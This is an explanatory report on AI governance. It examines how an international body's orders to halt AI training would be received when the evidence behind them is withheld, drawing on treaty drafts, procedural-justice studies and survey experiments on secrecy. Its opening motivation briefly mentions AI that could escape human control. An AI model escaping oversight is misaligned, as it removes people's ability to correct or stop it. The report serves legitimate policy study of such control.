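# Legitimacy and Compliance When AI Training Halts Rest on Undisclosed Evidence

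## What is a halt based on undisclosed evidence, and what could it cost?

A halt is an order by an international body, the halting body, to stop AI training above some limit, either for a time or until a condition is met. Researchers who fear that advanced AI could help people build weapons, or could escape human control, have proposed treaties that would allow such orders. A trigger finding is the halting body's official conclusion that an AI system has reached the capability at which a halt applies. The finding rests on evidence such as test results, inspectors' reports, or perhaps an intercepted message. This evidence is undisclosed if those bound by the order, or the wider public, may not see it. They then have to decide whether to go along with a very expensive halt without seeing the evidence for it.

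In a hypothetical case, inspectors from a halting body test a model that a company is still training. They give laboratory problems to volunteers without specialist training, and the volunteers who use the model solve the ones that normally defeat amateurs trying to make a biological weapon. The body concludes that the model gives decisive help and orders every developer to stop training at that scale. The company asks for proof, but the proof is the volunteers' conversations with the model, which contain that help. The body therefore announces its conclusion and withholds the evidence. The company loses what it has spent on the run. A rival government wonders whether the leading country arranged the halt, and biologists who have heard alarming claims before want to see the method.

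### Two reasons for withholding evidence

Evidence is hazardous if publishing it would help someone cause harm. The volunteers' conversations are of this kind, and governments have long kept such material secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret until officials release it, even if a private company produced it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the development of superhuman AI postponed.

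A different reason for withholding evidence is to protect intelligence sources. If the finding had rested on an informant inside a secret data centre, publishing the report would have exposed the informant and shown the state concerned how the information got out. A halting body would probably depend a good deal on such evidence, since it would have few spies of its own. Scher and colleagues expect their coalition to rely mainly on intelligence that member states choose to hand over. Under the originator-control principle, common in intelligence sharing, the recipient of a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the agency that supplied it, possibly not even to an oversight body. The halting body might therefore have no right to publish the evidence even if it wanted to.

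Secrecy that protects a source benefits different parties than secrecy about hazardous evidence. Hiding a source serves the state that owns it. The accused state, and everyone who distrusts the accuser, would be better off seeing the evidence, and an accuser who had fabricated it would also be expected to refuse to show it. When the evidence itself is hazardous, every party has a reason to keep it secret, including the party that the finding hurts, because a recipe for a pathogen threatens its citizens as much as anyone's.

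That common interest extends only to keeping the recipe from terrorists and the general public. It gives a government no reason to be content that the US and Chinese governments have read the transcripts when its own scientists have not. Outsiders also cannot check whether the withheld evidence is really hazardous. A body with weak evidence could call it hazardous and refuse to release it, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

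### What two treaty proposals provide

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs. They measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs during training. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The ban depends only on a run's size, so applying it takes no judgement about danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can predict with confidence, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do, so they limit computation instead.

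They do add one power to order a halt based on a trigger finding about capability. When monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the coalition's technical body can pause one training run, or a whole class of runs, until it thinks it safe to go on. The same article requires the technical body to share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, but does not require it to show the evidence to the developer, other members or the public.

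The two great powers would see everything, because a later article forbids the technical body to filter or withhold information from them. Other members would get much less. The technical body may give them a summary of test results, and its Director-General may release more, to them or to the public, if this seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A state can take a complaint to the Executive Council, where at first only the two great powers sit, and the council can have the technical body hold closed technical sessions.

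The treaty's firmest duty to explain applies to the use of force. A state that sabotages or bombs AI facilities under the treaty must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, at the outset or as soon as security permits. A pause order carries no such duty. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so neither the United States nor China would ever have to obey a pause based on evidence it had not seen, though other countries might have to.

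*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and several other countries, would set a threshold of computing power and audit every model above it during training. If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the state parties must make sure that development pauses. The recommendations include no rule on what the other parties get to see. This matters because an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the paper expects institutes to recognise one another's results. Chinese and American institutes, for example, would have to take each other's findings largely on trust.

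They also report Luca Righetti's argument about what kind of test would persuade people. Current tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably harmless in that respect, but one that can may still be useless to an amateur trying to build a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Such a trial would also suit a halting body because it could publish the success rates while withholding the protocols.

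Most plans for international limits restrict computing power, as these two do at their first stage. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead considers limits on capability, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help, and finds that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that would withstand developers' attempts to evade them. The more a treaty relies on capability limits, the more its orders will depend on test results that somebody has a reason to hide.

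### No international halt so far

As of early December 2026, no international body has ordered a halt. International plans for controlling AI computing power were still conceptual or in early negotiation in April, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and they depend on monitoring technology that is not yet fit for the job.

Existing arrangements are voluntary. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms by signing the Paris Call, an initiative of the French president, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Fauchet (2026) welcomed the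 idea in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* but argued that limits will fail without a truly global agreement. In International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the chances of a global pause "very low" but says it is worth trying for. The US intervened in AI in June and December 2026 on grounds that outsiders could not see, but it acted alone, and neither intervention stopped training above a limit.

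Any evidence about how people would react to a halt therefore comes by analogy, from sanctions, security restrictions on companies and experiments with hypothetical decisions.

### A ladder of disclosure

A halting body has more choices than silence and full publication. In the invented case it could give the world any of the following:

1. Nothing. The order goes out without grounds.
2. The bare conclusion: the model gives decisive help with a biological weapon.
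3. The decision criteria, meaning the conditions, published in advance, that must hold before the body may order a halt. One might be that amateurs with the model outperform amateurs without it by a stated margin.
4. A statement of reasons, which is a written explanation of why the body found the criteria met: how many volunteers took part, how large the margin was, who ran the trial, with the biology left out.
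5. The evidence itself, shown to vetted outsiders, who read the transcripts under security rules and report whether they bear out the finding.
6. Full publication.

Some steps up the ladder of disclosure add more danger than others. Publishing the criteria reveals little about any particular model, because the body writes them before it has found anything, though developers do learn what the tests will look for. Publishing even the bare conclusion lets would-be attackers know which model is worth stealing. Trust rises most when vetted outsiders can read the transcripts, because they can check whether the body's account is true, while people given at most a statement of reasons can check only whether it is consistent.

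Getting outsiders that far is hard when they are rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country might test another's model without either side giving away secrets. One method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The tester would still need assurance that the model in the sealed area is the same one the developer is training or using. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a determined government. Even with secure chips, they judge the science of testing models too young to settle many of the important questions.

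### Legitimacy as a standard and as a belief

"Legitimate" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In moral and political philosophy, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, whatever people think of it. In much of social science, legitimacy depends on what people believe. The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), defines it as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution, and makes no claim about whether the belief is justified.

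In this report, legitimacy means the belief among those affected that an institution has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. This belief may not match whether the institution deserves to be obeyed. Most of those affected may disbelieve a scrupulous halting body whose finding is correct, or willingly obey a corrupt one that invented its finding. Whether states *should* obey an order based on evidence they cannot see is a serious question, but no one can answer it from surveys and compliance records.

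Hurd notes that belief in a rule's legitimacy can come from its substance, or from the procedure or source that produced it. When the evidence for a halt is undisclosed, people lose much of the substance and cannot judge whether the finding is right. They can still judge who made it and how, so the halt's legitimacy has to depend more on procedure and source.

### Why anyone would obey

Hurd gives three reasons why actors obey rules. Under coercion, an actor obeys because it fears punishment. Coercion requires enormous resources for surveillance and enforcement, and compliance drops when nobody is watching. Under self-interest, an actor obeys because doing so benefits it, but it keeps recalculating and stops obeying when another option benefits it more. Under legitimacy, an actor obeys because it thinks it ought to, and only breaking the rule takes special thought.

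Suppose a developer decides whether to obey a halt by weighing its own interests. Let *B* be what it gains by continuing training, *S* the penalty for defying the halt and *p* the chance of incurring that penalty. On Hurd's account of deterrence, a risk-neutral developer stops if *pS* is greater than *B*. If it also thinks the training might end in a disaster that would hurt the developer itself, with an expected loss of *D*, it stops if *pS* + *D* is greater than *B*. Hurd insists that legitimacy works before this calculation rather than adding a term to it. It changes what the actor takes its interests to be, so a developer who accepts the halting body's authority may never do the calculation.

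Secrecy can weaken the belief that the halting body has the right to decide. It can also lower *D*, because a developer who has seen no evidence may estimate the danger as close to zero. The halting body must then rely on *p* and *S*, which it can raise only by paying for more inspectors or threatening heavier penalties.

### Legitimacy cost and compliance cost

Acceptance is willingness to go along with a particular decision, whether or not one likes it. Compliance is behaviour that conforms to the decision, whatever the motive. The legitimacy cost of a halt is the acceptance it loses because its evidence is undisclosed. Its compliance cost is the compliance it loses for the same reason, plus the extra monitoring and enforcement needed to make up for that loss.

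Both costs are differences between the actual halt and the same halt with its evidence published. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 people in 100 would accept the halt after full publication and 55 accept it on the conclusion alone. The legitimacy cost is then 15 percentage points. The 30 who would refuse even after publication don't count towards it, because they object to halts and not to secrecy.

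A halt can lose legitimacy without losing much compliance, or the reverse. With inspectors in every data centre, acceptance of the halt could collapse while training stayed off, and the effect on compliance would show up as spending on inspectors instead of as violations. Or a government might fully accept the body's right to decide but doubt this particular danger because it has seen no evidence, and let a favoured company keep training.

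How much lost acceptance matters depends on which of Hurd's reasons for compliance a treaty relies on. Scher and colleagues provide for plenty of coercion, from sanctions to military strikes. Finke assumes that states cannot switch off each other's chips, in which case a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Reputation seems less reliable when the evidence is secret, because a state that resumes training can call the finding a pretext, and governments that never saw the evidence have little basis for disputing that. The problem may return when the halt is due to end. Finke warns that even with a clearly worded condition for relaxing the limits, the parties may lack evidence they all trust.

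Hurd's scheme applies to a halt better than his confidence in legitimacy does. His main example is the norm that states do not interfere in each other's territory, which is old and which most governments take for granted. Such legitimacy develops through habit, and he concedes that in the short run it takes more to establish than coercion does. A new body ordering its first halt would have no habit of obedience to rely on. He also warns that compliance does not reveal motive. Developers that stop after a secret finding may trust the body, fear the penalty or have already been short of chips, and nobody could tell which from a record of who stopped.

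## Does fair procedure make people accept decisions they dislike?

A new halting body could not rely on an established habit of obedience, so it would have to win acceptance partly through the way it decides. Psychologists use the term "procedural justice" for the perceived fairness of how an authority decides. They contrast it with "outcome favourability", which is how far a decision gives people what they wanted. A halt is a very unfavourable outcome for a company that has to abandon a training run. The company's acceptance would therefore depend largely on whether a fair procedure can make up for a bad outcome, and on how fair a procedure still seems when its evidence is secret.

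### From mock trials to Chicago

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s with mock trials. In one experiment, students played a business game and then faced a charge of spying on a rival team. Some had a lawyer who argued their side, as in an American court. Others had a single investigator who presented the evidence for both sides, as in many European courts. The students thought the adversarial trial was fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people want control over the process, meaning a say in which evidence and arguments reach the judge, and that people who have this control will let someone else decide the verdict.

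Two other psychologists, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, thought this explanation incomplete. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), they argued that people also treat procedure as a sign of their standing in a group, and that an authority shows them they are full members by hearing them out. A 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley fits this view. Students who could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it still thought the procedure fairer than did students who could not comment at all.

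If Thibaut and Walker are right, a developer that cannot see the evidence has lost most of what makes a procedure fair. Lind and Tyler's view implies that the halting body can still preserve some of that fairness by listening carefully to the developer, even when the developer has little chance of changing the result.

Tyler then studied the question outside the laboratory. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. They asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and what they thought of the authorities, the risk of punishment and the morality of the offences. Tyler studied the effect of experience only among people who had dealt with the police or courts themselves, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Those who felt fairly treated tended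 to keep their good opinion of the authorities even when the result went against them.

In *Obeying the Law in America*, a summary for general readers, Tyler reports that legitimacy and personal morality both influenced compliance. Morality gives people a strong reason to obey laws against murder, which most people think is wrong anyway, but a weaker reason to obey laws against copying software, which many see as harmless. Training a large model is more like copying software, because a developer that has seen no evidence of danger will not think it wrong to continue. A halt therefore has to rely on legitimacy and the fear of penalties.

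### What secrecy does to each element of fairness

Researchers usually measure four elements of procedural justice: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Undisclosed evidence damages some of them much more than others.

Voice is the chance to present one's case before the authority decides. A developer facing a halt can still submit its own safety tests and argue that the decision criteria are wrong, but it cannot answer evidence it has not seen. How much this limits voice depends on why the evidence is secret. If the evidence is volunteers' conversations with the developer's model, the developer can repeat the trial with its own volunteers. If it is an informant's report of a hidden training run, the accused government does not know which building or month to account for and can offer only a general denial. Developers who must also stop, though nobody tested their models, have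 little to say in either case.

Neutrality means the authority relies on facts and applies the same rules to everyone. Outsiders normally check this by comparing cases. A Chinese developer would want to know whether the halting body would have stopped an American model with the same results, but if both sets of results are secret, it cannot tell. Published criteria help a little because everyone can see that the same threshold applies to all, but they do not show whether the testers tried equally hard to reach it with each model. Secrecy probably harms neutrality more than it harms any other element of fair procedure.

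Keeping evidence secret does little to stop inspectors from treating people with respect. They can still give notice, guard trade secrets and be polite to staff. Disclosing the evidence to some parties but not others does threaten that respect. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members that receive only summaries could take this as a sign that they rank lower.

The remaining element is the belief that an authority sincerely wants to do right. People judge motives partly by how open and honest the authority is. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, which applies the four elements to people caught breaking rules in protected areas, lists honesty and transparency in decision-making as signs of trustworthiness. A halting body with secret evidence can offer less of both, but it can still show its motives through its actions. A halt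 is harder to dismiss as a trick if it sets back its sponsors as much as their rivals. If the evidence comes from a government that stands to gain, it invites suspicion however carefully the body has checked it.

### Muslim New Yorkers and counterterrorism policing

Counterterrorism policing resembles a halt because much of it relies on informants and intelligence that the public never sees. *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq, 2010) reported telephone interviews with 300 Muslim residents of New York (response rate 47 per cent), where the police had placed informants in mosques. Respondents said how fairly they thought the police carried out antiterrorism policy, whether they thought the authorities had sought their community's views when making it, and whether they would work with the police or report a threat.

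Perceived fairness in carrying out the policy was among the best predictors of both legitimacy and general cooperation, with standardised coefficients of 0.26 and 0.27 respectively. (A coefficient of 0.26 means that when perceived fairness rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same, legitimacy rises by about a quarter of a standard deviation.) Consultation in making the policy predicted willingness to report threats, with a coefficient of 0.19. Beliefs about how serious terrorism was and how effective the police were predicted neither general cooperation nor willingness to report threats.

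Tyler and colleagues found that respondents who believed the police often searched people in public tended to think the police unfair, but they found no strong link of this kind for informants and surveillance. People may mind secret information-gathering less than humiliation in the street. That is mildly encouraging for a body that relies on intelligence to halt AI training, though the survey did not cover the harder case, in which an authority uses secret information against someone who cannot answer it.

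The survey also found that, among people who did not think terrorism was a serious problem, those who saw more police intrusion had a lower opinion of the police and were less willing to cooperate (a correlation of −0.26). Among people who did think it was serious, the correlation nearly disappeared (−0.08). Perceived fairness mattered about equally in both groups (0.37 and 0.40). By analogy, people who already fear advanced AI might tolerate intrusive inspections but would still object to unfair ones.

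While 86 per cent agreed that the officers were legitimate authorities whom people should obey, only 63 per cent said they would accept decisions they disagreed with. Tyler and colleagues relied on what people said they would do and did not observe whether anyone did it.

### From good opinions to compliance

The link is weaker for obedience to the law. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies of how people regard police, courts, prisons and tax offices. Perceived fairness correlated with legitimacy at 0.47, but compliance correlated with legitimacy at only 0.14 and with perceived fairness at only 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so fairness shares about 22 per cent of its variation with legitimacy but only 1 per cent with compliance.

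Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence because they can show which came first. In those studies, the three correlations were 0.37, 0.23 and 0.06. Walters and Bolger then estimated two paths from fairness to compliance, one direct and one through legitimacy. In the long-term studies, the direct path vanished but the indirect path remained, with coefficients of 0.32 from fairness to legitimacy and 0.22 from legitimacy to compliance. Multiplying these gives 0.07, so one standard deviation more perceived fairness goes with about 0.07 standard deviations more compliance.

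A small average improvement in compliance can make a large difference to a police force that deals with millions of people. A training halt binds only the few developers able to train the largest models, and a single developer that keeps training can defeat its purpose. The halt's success therefore depends on the least willing developer, whose behavior is hard to predict from an average.

Most early studies came from the United States, but the pooled samples include some from China. Perceived fairness and legitimacy correlated at 0.42 among 711 Chinese secondary-school students and 0.52 among 929 Chinese adults, similar to the correlations found elsewhere. However, Tyler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people in China reacted less strongly to unfair procedures than people in other countries did.

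### Does fairness cause any of this?

Correlations cannot show that treating people more fairly would change how they behave. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that people who think the police are fair also tend to obey the law, but see no good evidence that thinking so makes them more law-abiding. In their view, people's opinions of authorities are shaped by a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, and one or two encounters with an officer add little. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, also criticise researchers for treating one-off surveys as proof of causation. The objection has some force for AI training halts, because a government's trust in an international body would reflect decades of dealings with the states behind it, and one well-run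 case might not change it much.

Randomised trials can test for cause, because chance decides who receives the fairer treatment. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial on 120 high-crime street blocks in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Half of the 28 officers received 40 hours of training in the four elements of procedural justice and were sent to a random half of the blocks for nine months. Observers who rode along without knowing which officers were trained saw the trained officers give people more voice and show far less disrespect. Trained officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, and recorded crime was 14 per cent lower on their blocks than on the comparison blocks.

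Surveys before and after showed no significant effect on how fair or legitimate residents thought the police were. Weisburd and colleagues concede that this does not support the theory that fair treatment works by raising legitimacy. They suggest that untrained officers, who still supplied roughly 40 to 50 per cent of police time on these blocks, may have hidden the improvement. But residents reported less harassment and less excessive force than people on the comparison blocks, so they did notice some improvement.

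Other programmes had similar results. The systematic review *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, by Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, covered police programmes that tried to raise legitimacy or used at least one of the four elements. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* gives pooled results from a review of this kind, covering 28 studies. People in the programmes had 1.62 times the odds of complying or cooperating, so if 50 in 100 people would otherwise do so, about 62 would with a programme. Only eight evaluations measured compliance or cooperation, and they combined the two. People in the programmes also had 1.47 times the odds of reporting fair treatment. The estimated effect on legitimacy was positive too, but too uncertain to rule out chance.

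In defence of the theory, Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) reviewed a wider body of work and argued that legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as effectively as fear of punishment does. In a 2017 reply to Nagin and Telep, Tyler argued that experiments in other settings provide enough causal evidence for police reform to go ahead. Nagin and Telep answer that their main complaint was always that single encounters have little influence on people's opinions compared with everything else that forms them, not that there are too few randomised trials. They still favour fair treatment for its own sake.

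In the trials, decent conduct by officials seems to reduce friction, which gives a halting body a reason to behave well. The trials are much weaker evidence that governments or developers would come to believe in the body's authority as a result. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that a policing tactic that wins compliance still needs moral and legal scrutiny. The same concern applies to a halting body, which could hold courteous hearings about a mistaken finding while secrecy made the mistake harder to catch.

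### Winners and losers

Peter Esaiasson and three colleagues in Sweden doubt that governments can gain much acceptance through procedure. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments that varied both how an authority decided and what it decided. In 18, people read about decisions such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, made by politicians, experts or a referendum. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes about $290 on average, and each class either donated it to Doctors Without Borders or kept it for a party. Participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

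Getting one's preferred outcome raised acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did, even when that procedure was a direct vote, probably the strongest tool a government has. It rarely mattered whether experts or elected politicians decided. An additional experiment on local begging bans, with 1,001 Swedish adults, showed the same pattern. So did two experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, in which people who got their way found the decision much more acceptable than those who did not.

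This is compatible with the strong correlations in earlier research. Let *A* be the effect of the actual procedure on how fair people think it is, and *B* the effect of that perception on acceptance. If procedure works only through perceived fairness, its total effect is *A* × *B*. Outcomes affect both acceptance directly (*D*) and how fair people think the procedure is (*C*), so their total effect is *D* + *C* × *B*. Esaiasson and colleagues found that *B* was large but *A* was often modest. In an invented example with scales from 0 to 1, if a reform raises perceived fairness by 0.2 and *B* is 0.5, acceptance rises by only 0.1.

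In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who disliked the outcome also thought the procedure less fair. Developers whose training runs are halted will complain that the evidence is secret, many of them sincerely, but some would have found another fault in the procedure if the evidence had been public. Counting their complaints would therefore overstate how much secrecy reduces the halt's legitimacy, and lead the halting body to expect too much from disclosure.

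Fair procedure matters even less on some issues. Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist in which procedure made no difference when people thought the issue was important, and work by Linda Skitka that found the same for people who had strong moral convictions about the outcome. A government that regards AI as vital to its survival would be hard to persuade with a hearing.

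Two features of the Swedish experiments make them a poor guide to secrecy. The main procedures were all ordinary and respectable, and the researchers never withheld the grounds for a decision. A referendum and a council vote may differ much less than an open decision and a secret one, a contrast that survey experiments on foreign policy test more directly. The decisions also applied to everybody, whereas most earlier research dealt with decisions about individuals, such as a refused building permit, where procedure may matter more. A halt is both a general policy for the public and an order to particular companies.

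Explanation seems to help somewhat. In separate work, Esaiasson and co-authors found that people rewarded politicians more for listening and explaining than for following majority opinion. People who didn't get the decision they wanted were again reluctant to believe that anyone had listened.

### When people cannot judge the outcome

Procedure may matter more for a secret finding than it did in the Swedish experiments. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome*, argued that people rely on procedure when they lack the information to judge a result directly. Someone who knows what they received but not what others received cannot tell whether their share is fair, so they judge it by whether the process seemed fair. In two experiments, people reacted more strongly to the procedure when they did not know how others had fared. Members of the public who hear of a halt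 are in a similar position, since they cannot tell whether the danger is real.

The parallel is weaker for the developer, which knows exactly what it loses from the halt and lacks only proof that the loss was necessary. The parallel also fails because participants in such experiments could see the procedure, whereas secret evidence hides part of the procedure along with the grounds for the outcome. Neutrality, the most useful substitute for the evidence, is also hard to check.

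People then have to rely on what they already think of the authority. Later experiments found that procedure matters less when people know whether an authority is trustworthy. Rival governments usually believe they know this about each other. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, argue from two experiments that when an authority belongs to another group, people's reactions depend heavily on whether they expect it to be biased. A Chinese company would probably see an American-led halting body as belonging to another group, and an American company would probably see a Chinese-led body the same way.

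Fair procedure can encourage cooperation even among people who distrust an authority. *Promoting Muslims’ cooperation with police in counter-terrorism* found that it did more for cooperation among Muslims who questioned the legitimacy of the police or of counterterrorism laws than among those who did not. But people can see how police officers treat them and revise their opinion, while people who doubt a body that halts AI training can do so only if enough of its procedure is visible. Fair procedure should therefore help most with undecided publics and with governments that have no leading AI company at stake, and least with the developers and rival powers whose compliance matters most.

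### From people to companies and states

The evidence so far comes from individuals, and it applies best to people who work for AI developers. A halt would depend on engineers reporting hidden training runs. In New York, Tyler and colleagues measured how willing people were to report a threat, and the strongest predictor was how much they identified with America, with a coefficient of 0.28. Few engineers would feel that kind of attachment to a new international body. Consultation also predicted reporting, so it might partly make up for this, and the body can consult engineers about its decision criteria before it has any evidence to withhold.

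Fair procedure is less likely to persuade a company than its staff. Managers may leave a hearing convinced that the inspectors were honest and still have to tell shareholders why they gave up a valuable model without seeing proof. That duty makes the outcome matter more to them than it would to a private person. Studies of multinational companies suggest that managers of subsidiaries do care how head office reaches its decisions, but this may not apply to inspectors from outside the company, because a subsidiary already belongs to the organisation that gives it orders.

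Lind and Tyler's explanation assumes that members of a group want to be in good standing with it. Many governments want good standing with other governments, so being heard and respected may matter to them. But a government that sees the halting body as its rival's tool has no standing there to protect, and a hearing and respectful treatment alone are unlikely to persuade it to stop training.

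## How do publics judge policies that rest on classified intelligence?

In the Swedish experiments on decision-making, no authority hid its grounds. Foreign policy researchers have tested secrecy more directly, with survey experiments that randomly assign respondents to different versions of a story, such as one in which the government informs the public and one in which it does not. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording. The stories are about rebels, negotiations and hackers, not AI training, but in some of them respondents are asked to accept a claim that only an intelligence agency can check, much as the public would be after a trigger finding.

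### Secret military operations

Polls suggest that Americans dislike covert action. When a 2012 poll asked how far the United States should go to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, covert action had less support than open military action. Such polls cannot show whether people object to the secrecy or expect a covert operation to fail. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, addressed this by keeping the operation and its result the same and varying whether the public knew about it.

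Myrick ran three experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 US adults. Every respondent read two stories, each about a foreign crisis, one involving a dictator who tortures his people and the other a civil war about to spread. In one story the US government told the public what it was doing, and in the other it kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7. They rated it again after learning that, a year later, no Americans had died, many civilians had, and the operation had either achieved its aim or failed.

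The table shows how many points secrecy and success added to or took from approval.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before people knew the result | Secrecy, after they knew it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Some respondents read that the public opposed the operation | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy gave no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

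In the first experiment, secrecy lowered average approval from about 4.2 to 3.6, a tenth of the scale's range. Most of that drop disappeared once people knew the result, and success affected approval several times as much as secrecy did. Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for openness and will readily give it up for a good result. A fourth sample of 1,000 people, who read the whole story at once and gave a single rating, cared even less about secrecy.

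In the second experiment, some respondents read that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed interfering. This lowered approval by about 0.3 points, but people showed no sign of minding secrecy more when the government defied public opinion. In the third, respondents read that military experts saw no advantage in secrecy and that the government had kept the operation secret anyway. The penalty for secrecy was then about 50 per cent larger than in the first experiment, and more than half of it remained after people learned the result. It seems that people tolerate secrecy better when they can assume it has a purpose. A halting body could easily explain why it withheld conversations that teach someone to make a pathogen, but less easily why it withheld the number of volunteers.

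Success would raise public support for a halt much less than it did for these operations. Myrick cites the US invasion of Panama in December 1989, which about 32 per cent of Americans supported beforehand and about 82 per cent supported once Panama's ruler had surrendered. If a halt works, the disaster does not happen, and the public sees only that a company has lost a great deal of money. Sceptics can say there was never any danger. People would therefore judge a halt much as Myrick's respondents judged the operations before they knew the result, when secrecy reduced support the most.

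There are two reasons not to apply the 0.6-point figure directly to a halt. The government in Myrick's stories hid the whole operation, whereas a halting body would announce its order and hide only the evidence, which people may mind less. On the other hand, the stories presented the dictator's crimes as facts, so respondents had no reason to doubt the threat. If a secret finding triggered a halt, people would mainly wonder whether the threat was real.

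### When secrecy makes information look better

Secrecy can also work in an authority's favour. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) argues from three experiments that people use secrecy as a shortcut for judging quality, assuming that information the government has classified is probably good. In the first experiment, participants gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, participants read documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council, and thought the information was better when the documents were secret. The third repeated this result with a National Security Council document and also found that people thought better of others' decisions when they were based on secret information.

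The last of these results is the most relevant to a halt, because the public would be judging a decision that others had made on secret evidence. Some people might assume that inspectors who classify their evidence have found something serious. However, participants in the document experiments could read what they were judging, while the public would not see the evidence for a halt. The documents also carried the names of powerful American institutions, and a new international body would have no such name. The shortcut would also help a body with weak evidence as much as one with strong evidence, which gives officials a bad reason to classify.

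Governments often release secrets selectively, for instance through officials who brief reporters anonymously. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two experiments on nationally representative samples that tested how such briefings affect support for covert action. Messages from unnamed officials raised support more than messages from named officials. Respondents seem to have taken the anonymous messages as a sign that the operation was succeeding, and the effect did not depend on party.

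This is weaker support for secrecy than it may appear. The study compared unnamed officials with named ones, so it cannot show that people prefer hints to evidence. Officials defending a halt would also have little success to hint at, for the reason already given. An unnamed inspector could still tell a newspaper how alarming the test results were, which might persuade some readers, but developers could brief reporters anonymously too.

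### The reason for the secrecy

People care why an authority keeps something secret. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) describes a survey experiment with US adults that varied the reason a government gave for negotiating an agreement in secret. Respondents generally disliked the secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

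A halting body that withholds evidence because it is hazardous has one of the more acceptable reasons for secrecy. But in the experiment, the researcher told respondents the government's reason. In a real dispute, the body would say it was protecting the world from a recipe for a weapon, and the developer would reply that the body was avoiding scrutiny. Stating a good reason probably helps, but less than it did in the experiment, where nobody disputed it.

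An older survey gives an idea of how many people will accept secrecy for a good reason. Smith, Mansfield and Klaiber (2010), in *Do Citizens Want the Truth about Terrorist Threats Regardless of the Consequences?*, questioned 2,383 people in large American metropolitan areas. Each respondent considered one of three cases:

- Federal agents have foiled a plot to destroy airports. Announcing the details might reveal how they identified the suspects.
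- Agents have foiled a plot to stop card payments for 48 hours, and the details might again reveal their methods.
- Terrorists have brought down an airliner. The government would blame the crash on something else, so that people would not become afraid to fly and ruin the airlines.

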